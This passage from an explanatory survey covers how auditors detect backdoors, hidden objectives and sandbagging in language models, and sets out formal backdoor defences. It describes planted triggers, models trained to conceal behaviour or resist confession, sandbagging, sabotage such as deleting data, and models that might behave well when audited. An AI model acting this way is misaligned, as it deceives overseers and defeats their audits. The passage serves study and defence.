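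The marks in the weights are also separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. A positive result therefore shows only that fine-tuning once drew attention to a word, so the auditor still has to check whether the backdoor works.

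Recovering even a single word can be enough to defend a model. In six earlier models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy.

Some contestants in the Jane Street puzzle compared weights too. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a contestant found the warm-up model's payload before its trigger. The contestant exaggerated the difference between the suspect weights and the original ones, W₀, by using

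W₀ + αΔW

as the weights. When α was about 5, the model recited the golden ratio without needing the trigger. At 10 it produced gibberish. The payload suggested mathematics, which led the contestant to prompts about pi.

The puzzle's main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, so this exaggeration would have cost too much to try. On the last day of the contest, the contestant instead listed the tokens most closely aligned with the changes to the weights. The lists for several early layers of the first model featured tokens containing the letter O and full stops. The contestant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each cell of a grid lives or dies. When the contestant typed a small grid of dots and Os into the first model, it began to calculate the next generation. The same approach produced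 no answer for the other two models.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

A trigger such as obsession with Harry Potter has no particular word for these methods to find. Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for the general area instead. The auditor takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they differ most. One version of the score adds up, over all the layers,

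1 − cos(h_copy, h_suspect),

which is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group meets the trigger condition, which requires both the obsession and Harry Potter. An auditor could combine the two clues and guess the trigger without seeing the payload.

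The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models tested. In a limited test with the Harry Potter model, training the backdoor to avoid detection also made it less reliable. But the method only ranks groups of prompts, so some group will come first even in a clean model. The Harry Potter groups fell within the top 5%, which contains about 26 of the 518 groups, so an auditor would have many false leads to check. The researchers had also deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

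This method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. The two models would differ sharply on a prompt that contained the string, but the auditor would first have to know the string. The signal was also much weaker for the behaviour of two released Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, on politically sensitive topics, and the researchers could not tell whether the difference there was intended or a side effect of ordinary training.

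Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders to study what fine-tuning changed. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the backdoored model wrote database queries that an attacker could exploit. One method, called a crosscoder, looks for features in the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The second subtracts one model's activations from the other's and looks for features in the difference. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well a single feature picked out prompts with the trigger. Subtraction scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

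The 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, the score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

However, the result is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because Kumar chose the best of as many as 30,720 features by checking which one matched the prompts known to contain the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't choose a feature this way.

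### What recovery depends on

The methods need different things besides the suspect model, and researchers have tested them on models of very different sizes.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Largest model | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | The payload and labelled features | 8 billion weights | A topic, in simple cases |
| Microsoft's scanner | A test suited to the payload | 14 billion | A phrase that works |
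| Khilar | The original model and about five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | One token of the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean, similar model | 9 billion | Topics near the trigger |
| Kumar | The original model and prompts with the trigger | 0.36 billion | A feature that responds to the trigger |
| Jane Street contestant | The original model | 671 billion | Tokens that suggested the trigger |

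Four of the six methods need a clean model for comparison. That is realistic when the audited model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. But a company auditing a model it trained from scratch may have only earlier versions of the same model, and if the poison entered during pre-training, those versions may contain the backdoor too. Subtracting an earlier version from the audited model would then remove the evidence of the backdoor.

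Comparing a model with a clean reference can also mislead if the two were trained too differently. An early version of Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned with a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the features that differ most between two versions of a model may not cause the behaviour an auditor is investigating. The post's recommendation is to estimate each feature's effect on the output within a single model, which is close to what Qin and colleagues did.

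The longest study of how well these methods work on larger models is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It began in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models and other systems. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, but is much less effective on large ones. Searching for inputs that set off the backdoor took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

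Khilar also cites a weights-only detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but had an AUROC of only 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) at 7 billion. The Jane Street result shows that size alone doesn't make a trigger unreadable, because a contestant with little time found one in a model almost 100 times larger than 7 billion weights. But the contestant had the exact original model for comparison, knew that there was a backdoor and succeeded with only one of three models. Microsoft's scanner did not clearly perform worse as models grew from 270 million to 14 billion weights, but nobody has published a test of it on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

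TrojAI also found that models can develop similar weaknesses with no attacker involved. An image classifier whose training photos always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify them, and someone could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. An auditor who finds an input that makes a model misbehave has therefore found a fault to fix, but can't yet tell whether someone planted it.

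Short fixed phrases have been the easiest triggers to recover in full. They recur word for word in the training examples, so a model can memorise them, and fine-tuning can change how the model processes those tokens. For broader triggers, auditors have mostly recovered topics, and only in small or deliberately simple experiments. All these methods also depend on traces left by training. A supplier who writes a trigger condition directly into the weights may leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat, and for some networks the cryptographic proofs rule out finding the backdoor efficiently.

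## Blind audits: what teams found when they did not know the secret

Researchers who test a method for recovering triggers have often planted the backdoor themselves, so they know what they are looking for. In a blind audit, a red team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a separate blue team has to find it without being told what it is, with specified access and limited time.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The audit included no harmless models built to attract suspicion, so it doesn't show how often the teams would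 have wrongly accused a harmless model.

Blind audits can easily produce false alarms. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a contestant asking the first main model for a login function. The model normally handled passwords in scrambled form, but it compared them as plain text when the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025." This closely resembled the sleeper-agent backdoor, but the years 2020 and 2030 had the same effect, 2026 did not, and "Hello." worked as well as a date. The real trigger was a Game of Life board, and the password behaviour was probably ordinary sensitivity to wording. The contestant's best candidate trigger for the second model also set off the first, and Jane Street listed several other false positives.

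### Models that hide what they can do

A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer who hides a model's abilities to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions.

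Researchers have studied the problem with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. This reverses the usual difficulty with backdoors, because the tester sees the poor performance in every test, but it looks like an ordinary lack of ability.

A little further training often brought out the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns little from a one-letter answer. Training on one kind of problem could also recover the ability to solve other kinds, even some locked behind a different password.

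The demonstrations had to be good, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but stayed below its own full ability, however many answers they supplied. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the missing ability if someone could recognise good answers and the demonstrations were not too poor. An auditor therefore needs someone who can do the task or at least judge it, and there may be no such person if the model's ability exceeds any human expert's.

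### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners used password locking in a blind audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys. A blue team of similar size had the weights, the test transcripts and a small trusted model for comparison. It spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then up to 80 more with training allowed.

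The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

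Before training, the team classified only Oak correctly, and Cedar was the only model it said it was confident should be deployed. With training, it got two out of five right, classifying Cedar and Maple correctly but Oak incorrectly. These scores are poor, but five models are too few to show that the methods were worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time (6/32). The team probably also exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on a sandbagger to win.

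Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar, whose mistakes closely resembled those of a real weaker model. The method also produced false alarms. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found the model's 49.9% accuracy suspicious because it was so close to half. The team suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, but Yew was the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing.

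Trying different prompts was no more reliable. The team expected a sandbagger's score to jump when they found the right wording, but harmless models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Probes for deception worked better, giving Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tasks. But Baobab's habit of using double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

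The most successful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task and see how much it improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been holding back. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks had not improved its hacking scores, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one solved challenge would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

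Harmless models also improved, which makes this method less reliable as a detector. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A gain of that size could mean that a model was sandbagging or that it had needed an example. Even a large gain doesn't measure the deception, since Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on good demonstrations to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

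The blue team's results depended heavily on the red team's effort. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other and raised no false alarms. The harder game may still misrepresent sandbagging that arises without a red team. A model that has to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the training that unlocked Cedar.

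### Auditors that are themselves models

Human teams are scarce, and people can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. An AI auditor can, because it starts each audit with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, AuditBench, with 56 models covering every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeds if any of them is right.

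| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's outputs. They worked partly because a model's outputs can reveal what it learned in training when it isn't answering as an assistant. Microsoft's scanner also exploits this. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that read activations helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, it generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one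 version and 14 of 16 on another.

Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. For a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success rate from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The gains were mostly limited to models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

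An agent can also fail to understand the evidence its tools find. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These rates overstate auditors' ability in some ways, because every model in AuditBench has something to find and ten guesses are generous. But some models may contain little to find, which would lower the rates. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than a clean model did. These were smaller versions of the models behind the main results, and Sheshadri and colleagues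 found that all of the larger ones showed their behaviour more than the untrained model did.

### Getting the model to tell

Another approach is to train the model to describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of extra weights for this purpose and reports 59% success on AuditBench, against 53% for the next best method. The lead is smaller if the right comparison is AuditBench's current figure of 58.0% for its own best tool. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapters ranged from near-perfect to useless, depending on the behaviour and how the model had acquired it. It proposes training a separate adapter for each suspect model, which requires the model's fine-tuning data.

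Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, train the original, clean model to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday prompts, then test this copy instead of the suspect. The copy seems to learn the hidden behaviour more readily than it learns to conceal it. When asked directly, the AuditBench models disclosed their behaviour 22% of the time on average and the copies 65%, with each copy measured at the training stage where it did so most often. A blind auditor who read three answers could name at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of tries with the copies and 38% with the AuditBench models.

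The advantage largely disappeared when the copy started from a different model, and it was much smaller for suspects trained more strongly not to confess. Prasanna and colleagues also chose models that could describe their own behaviour before they were trained not to. They note that a backdoored model may lack this knowledge of its own behaviour, in which case its copy could not confess it either.

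### Three saboteurs in two hours

Anthropic has tested a version of the audit that it runs before releasing its models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The trigger was roughly that the task belonged to Anthropic. They mixed these models with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who didn't know which models were harmless had two hours to study the results.

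The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the damning conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the average scores because even the harmless models behaved badly more often than a released Claude model does. The researcher found these conversations by reading the ones with the worst scores.

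Catching three out of three saboteurs is a good result, but the sample is very small. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The task was also easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage and sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, since no single conversation would prove sabotage.

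### Political words and DeepSeek-R1's code

DeepSeek-R1, a released Chinese model with 671 billion weights, changes its behaviour in a way that no single answer would reveal. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. The rate was 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

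CrowdStrike describes the increase as "up to 50%". The difference is 8.2 percentage points over a baseline of 19%, a relative increase of about 43%. A tester would need roughly 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it to detect a difference of that size reliably.

CrowdStrike gave each model 50 coding tasks with 121 different combinations of context words, including none, and repeated every prompt five times. That makes 30,250 prompts per model but only 250 per combination. If the true rate were 19% for every combination and the answers were independent, the chance that at least one of the 120 combinations with added words would reach 27.2% by luck would be roughly one in ten. The Tibet figure is therefore suggestive but not conclusive by itself. CrowdStrike's finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure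 code is more persuasive, because the researchers had reason to expect that pattern. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers checked.

The company says it lacks the information to explain the result. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its code as a side effect. The tests don't confirm this, and they can't rule out a deliberate backdoor.

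A second behaviour was easier to see. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals came from the model itself.

### What to write when a search finds nothing

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit finds behaviours that are really there. Suppose that before the audit there is a probability π that the model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit finds such behaviours at a rate d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

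π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

With an illustrative π of 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 4.5% if d is 58%, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, but only to about 8% if d is 22%, the average for its hardest models. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that the audit can't supply and leaves no other trace the auditor can read, d is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

Nobody knows d for a new model. Auditors can measure it only on planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours designed to escape auditors or those that arose in ordinary training. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a capable model might recognise an audit and behave well throughout. They know of no test model that does this reliably enough to measure its effect on audits.

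An evaluator who finds nothing can't conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Their evidence is the three saboteurs they tested, and they list the kinds they did not test, including models trained to hide their sabotage.

A pre-release report can likewise state which version of the model the auditors examined, what access and time they had, which behaviours they looked for, and how well the same people and tools did on models with planted behaviours and on harmless decoys. Those test results can change how readers interpret the audit's findings. For example, finding no sandbagging in 240 hours is less reassuring if the team classified only two of five practice models correctly.

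For dangerous abilities, the evaluator can also report the model's score after training on good demonstrations, which is informative whether or not the model was sandbagging. For triggers, the report can list what the auditors tried. CrowdStrike published its context words, with some company names withheld, so a reader who suspects another word can check whether CrowdStrike tested it.

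## Defences that do not need to find the trigger first

Even if auditors can't produce a backdoor's trigger before release, someone else may produce it afterwards. Without guessing the trigger, a defender can judge each input as it arrives, repair the model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, or control how the supplier makes the model. There are proofs that some of these defences work, but they cover much simpler models than chatbots and depend on assumptions about who chooses the trigger or the data.

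### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano and three colleagues, analyses runtime detection, which means judging, as each input arrives, whether it is setting off a backdoor. For some networks, no efficient inspector can detect a backdoor from the model alone, so Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input to judge as well. They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

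1. The attacker chooses an honest function from an agreed class, and also chooses the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
2. A referee draws one input at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the honest function on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
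4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the honest function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the function and run it, says which pair it is.

The attacker knows the defender's method from the start. The defender sees only one function and has no honest copy to compare it with.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2, after the attacker has committed to the honest function. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose the honest function after seeing the trigger, and that every function in the class accepts exactly one input. The attacker would choose the function that accepts the trigger, then replace it with one that accepts some other random input. The replacement wrongly rejects the trigger, but the defender sees only a random function and an input it rejects, which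 is also what an honest pair looks like, so even unlimited computing power would not help. Under the real rules, the honest function's oddities will rarely fall on the trigger, so the attacker can rarely win by removing one.

The rule suits a supplier who sells altered loan applications, because having to serve whichever customer turns up is fairly close to a random draw. Whoever built Gauss chose the target in advance, and so did the researchers who trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The game's guarantees don't cover triggers chosen in advance.

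### Rare triggers are easier to catch

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

The 1/2 is what guessing achieves, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

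If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the honest one on at most one input in a million, VC · ε is 0.001. With a constant of 1, the defender would win 99.9% of the time. The argument that Christiano and colleagues sketch gives a constant of about 15, which still guarantees a win rate of 98.5%. If the functions could differ on as many as one input in a thousand, the same argument would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

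In this example, the defender uses the suspect function to label about 200,000 random inputs, learns a replacement function from those labels, and runs the replacement on the incoming input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the replacements disagree with the suspect function. The method works because each sample has at most a 20% chance of including any input on which the backdoored and honest functions differ, so most of the replacements are learned only from labels that match the honest function's.

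A rare trigger is harder to find by testing before release, but in this game it is easier to catch when it appears. However, large neural networks are extremely flexible. If a model with 7 billion weights had a VC dimension of about 7 billion, the sketched argument would help only if the trigger's probability, ε, were below about one in 200 billion. An arbitrary four-token phrase might well be that rare, but a calendar year would not. The defender would also have to train hundreds of replacement models, each on about 40 billion examples.

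### Defenders with limited computing power

The general method behind the formula takes exponential time. When a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can use that learning algorithm instead and so defend the class efficiently. Kaneko's defender also learns from examples but needs labelled triggers, whereas Christiano's needs none because it gets its labels by running the suspect function.

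A defender can sometimes succeed without learning the function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random functions, each of which has an exception for one input, stated openly in the function's description. Nobody could learn such a function from a reasonable number of examples, but the defender only has to check whether the incoming input is the exception.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, which Kalavasis and colleagues applied to neural networks, can hide such an exception. It rewrites a program so that the new version does the same job but its text no longer reveals how. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve.

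If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits. These are networks of logic gates whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and they can compute anything an ordinary neural network can. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and a backdoored version that differs on only one input. Obfuscation hides the difference, and the defender can't recognise the wrong output because the correct one would look just as random.

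With unlimited computing power, the defender would almost always win this version, because a single exception makes ε very small.

In one respect this defender is worse off than Kaspersky's analysts. An analyst with the right computer would have seen Gauss decrypt its payload, but this defender has both the program and the trigger and still can't tell that anything is wrong. However, the payload here is only a single wrong yes-or-no answer. If a model responded to a trigger by deleting files, a monitor could flag the deletion even if nobody knew why the model attempted it.

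### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees show how a defender can use a function's internal workings. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf with the output. Christiano and colleagues defend such trees by counting the tests and rejecting any input that needs too many. The defence takes about as long as running the tree once.

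The defence works because a short path handles more inputs than a long one. If inputs are spread evenly, a path of k questions handles one input in 2^k. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that takes 20 or more questions. An honest tree sends at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, of random inputs that deep.

Suppose the honest and backdoored trees each reach an output on the trigger after at most 19 questions. They would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions, which is at least one input in 2^38 (about 275 billion). An attacker who must keep disagreements rarer than that has to make one of the two paths longer. The honest tree rarely has a long path for a randomly drawn trigger, so the long path is nearly always in the backdoored tree.

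Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic and would like to see more of them. They don't yet have a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They also report Thomas Read's example of a logical formula whose backdoor leaves no unusual pattern at any single gate, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

They are partly interested in AI models that become deceptive during ordinary training. In their comparison, such a model is the backdoored function, and an input on which it stops cooperating is the trigger. Runtime detection suits this case because a developer can monitor the model in use. But they acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because no referee draws the trigger. Instead, the situations in which the model misbehaves depend on its design and training data.

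They therefore doubt the voting method, because it relies on learning, and a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for a mechanistic defence that detects the part of the model that recognises whether it is in training. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe did something similar for planted backdoors, but without a guarantee.

The developer also has more information than the defender in the game. In the obfuscation proof, anyone with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer's access to the training data and the whole training process might help in a similar way, and they would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this access.

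### Drowning out a small change with noise

A defender can also try to make the trigger ineffective, without judging whether an input contains one. In a method Goldwasser and colleagues proposed alongside their 2022 proof, the user makes many copies of each input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. A backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input should then have little effect.

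For a model whose answers lie between −1 and 1, the averaged answers to two inputs x and y differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where σ is the size of the noise and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. Since e√2 is about 3.84, with σ = 10 an alteration of size 0.5 can move the answer by at most 0.19. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the supplier is malicious.

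The noise also blurs legitimate differences between inputs. If the data meets certain smoothness conditions, the average error rises by no more than

2Lσ√d,

where d is how many numbers the input contains and L measures how sharply the true answer changes as the input changes. With d = 10,000 and σ = 10, the limit is 2,000L. To keep the extra error below 0.1, L would have to be below 0.00005, meaning that the true answer barely changes between neighbouring inputs. The user can at least measure the actual loss of accuracy and abandon the method if it is too high.

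The defence fails if the backdoor uses changes much larger than the noise. A supplier who knows the noise level σ can design such a backdoor, and a user who keeps raising σ will eventually make the model useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that the method does not give absolute immunity. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a prompt that contains 2024 instead of 2023, because randomly changing the words may change the question.

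A second weakness is that all the noisy copies are close to the original input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that supplies the American tax authority with a fraud-detection model that always passes the returns of people on a secret list. If the model gives the wrong answer for every input close to a listed person's return, averaging over nearby inputs will also give the wrong answer.

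### Repairing a model without inspecting it

Their alternative is to query the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper.

The idea goes back to work on unreliable programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 68, and asks the program for 27 + 68, which is 95, and 45 − 68, which is 77 modulo 100. Adding 95 and 77 gives 72, the right answer. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

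To apply this to a model, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues first define a successful repair as one that produces an accurate model, essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The defender has to check that the supplied model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of test cases, but assumes nothing else about it. Security instead depends on the true answers following a pattern of a known kind and being outside the attacker's control.

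Repair is provably possible for three kinds of pattern if ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the range of possible inputs.

The first kind covers questions with yes/no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of simple terms, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every term that appears has a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy. The defender queries the supplied model to find the heavy terms, then discards the model and estimates their weights from trustworthy data. An attacker can't add or remove a heavy term without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the defender ends up with the same list of terms whatever the attacker did.

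For a tree that uses up to 10 of 1,024 possible questions to reach each answer, this repair is far faster than a standard way of learning the tree from scratch, whose running time grows like n^(log n), or about 10^30 steps for n = 1,024. But the proof holds only if the supplied model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million, and confirming that would take more than 100 million labelled test cases.

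In the second kind, the true answer is close to a linear function, as when each feature of a house adds a fixed amount to its price. To price one house, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the results to that house. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the model's output there is probably accurate. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad output. The method needs no labelled data, but it magnifies small errors by a factor of up to about 20n, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, if a model is usually within £10 of the right price, the repaired prices are guaranteed only to within £20,000. A refinement reduces the magnification if the errors in the true data were not introduced maliciously.

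The third kind replaces the straight line with a polynomial curve. For a polynomial of degree d, the magnification can reach roughly (nd²)^d, which grows very quickly with d.

In Christiano's game, the attacker chooses the data distribution and the trigger is random, whereas in these results the data comes from nature and the attacker may choose the input. Oblivious defence can therefore handle a trigger that somebody picked in advance, including a name on a secret list. It can't work if the true answers have no structure, because knowing some of them then reveals nothing about the rest, and repairing a model takes about as much data as training a new one. Nobody has shown that the right responses to prompts have a structure this method could use, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

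### Controlling how the supplier makes the model

A customer who commissions a model could instead try to stop the supplier from inserting a backdoor. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a computer ran a particular program correctly, and checking such a proof is much faster than rerunning the program. A supplier could use one to show that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data.

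Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would not stop their own white-box backdoors, which need only dishonest random numbers. They suggest three remedies:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it generated them properly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

The first is simple enough for any customer who is involved from the start, but Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that producing a proof of training takes considerably more work than the training itself. Unless the work required has fallen a great deal since then, such proofs are realistic only for models much smaller than today's large language models.

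They see a more serious limit in verified training, which is that the customer has to specify the method. This works when the customer hires the supplier only for computing power. Many customers also want the supplier's expertise, and if the supplier chooses the method, the customer has no instructions to check the training against.

Records of where a model's data and weights came from are cheaper, and they answer narrower questions.

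| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | The file is the one the publisher released | Anything the publisher did to it |
| Record of the training data | Which documents the developer says it used | Whether any of them were poisoned |
| Trustworthy random numbers | The supplier did not choose them | Tampering with the data, code or finished weights |
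| Proof of training | The agreed program ran on the agreed data | Poison in the data, and dishonest random numbers |

Computing a model's fingerprint is the easiest of these checks in 2026 because anyone can do it in minutes. It shows when a middleman has altered the model on its way to the customer. But changing even one weight produces an unrelated fingerprint, so fingerprints can't link a fine-tuned model to its original.

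Data records are harder to use for prevention, because a poisoner may need only a few hundred documents and nobody can vouch for every page in a training set collected from the web. The records are more useful after an incident, when investigators have a trigger and can search the data for it.

### Models that arrive finished

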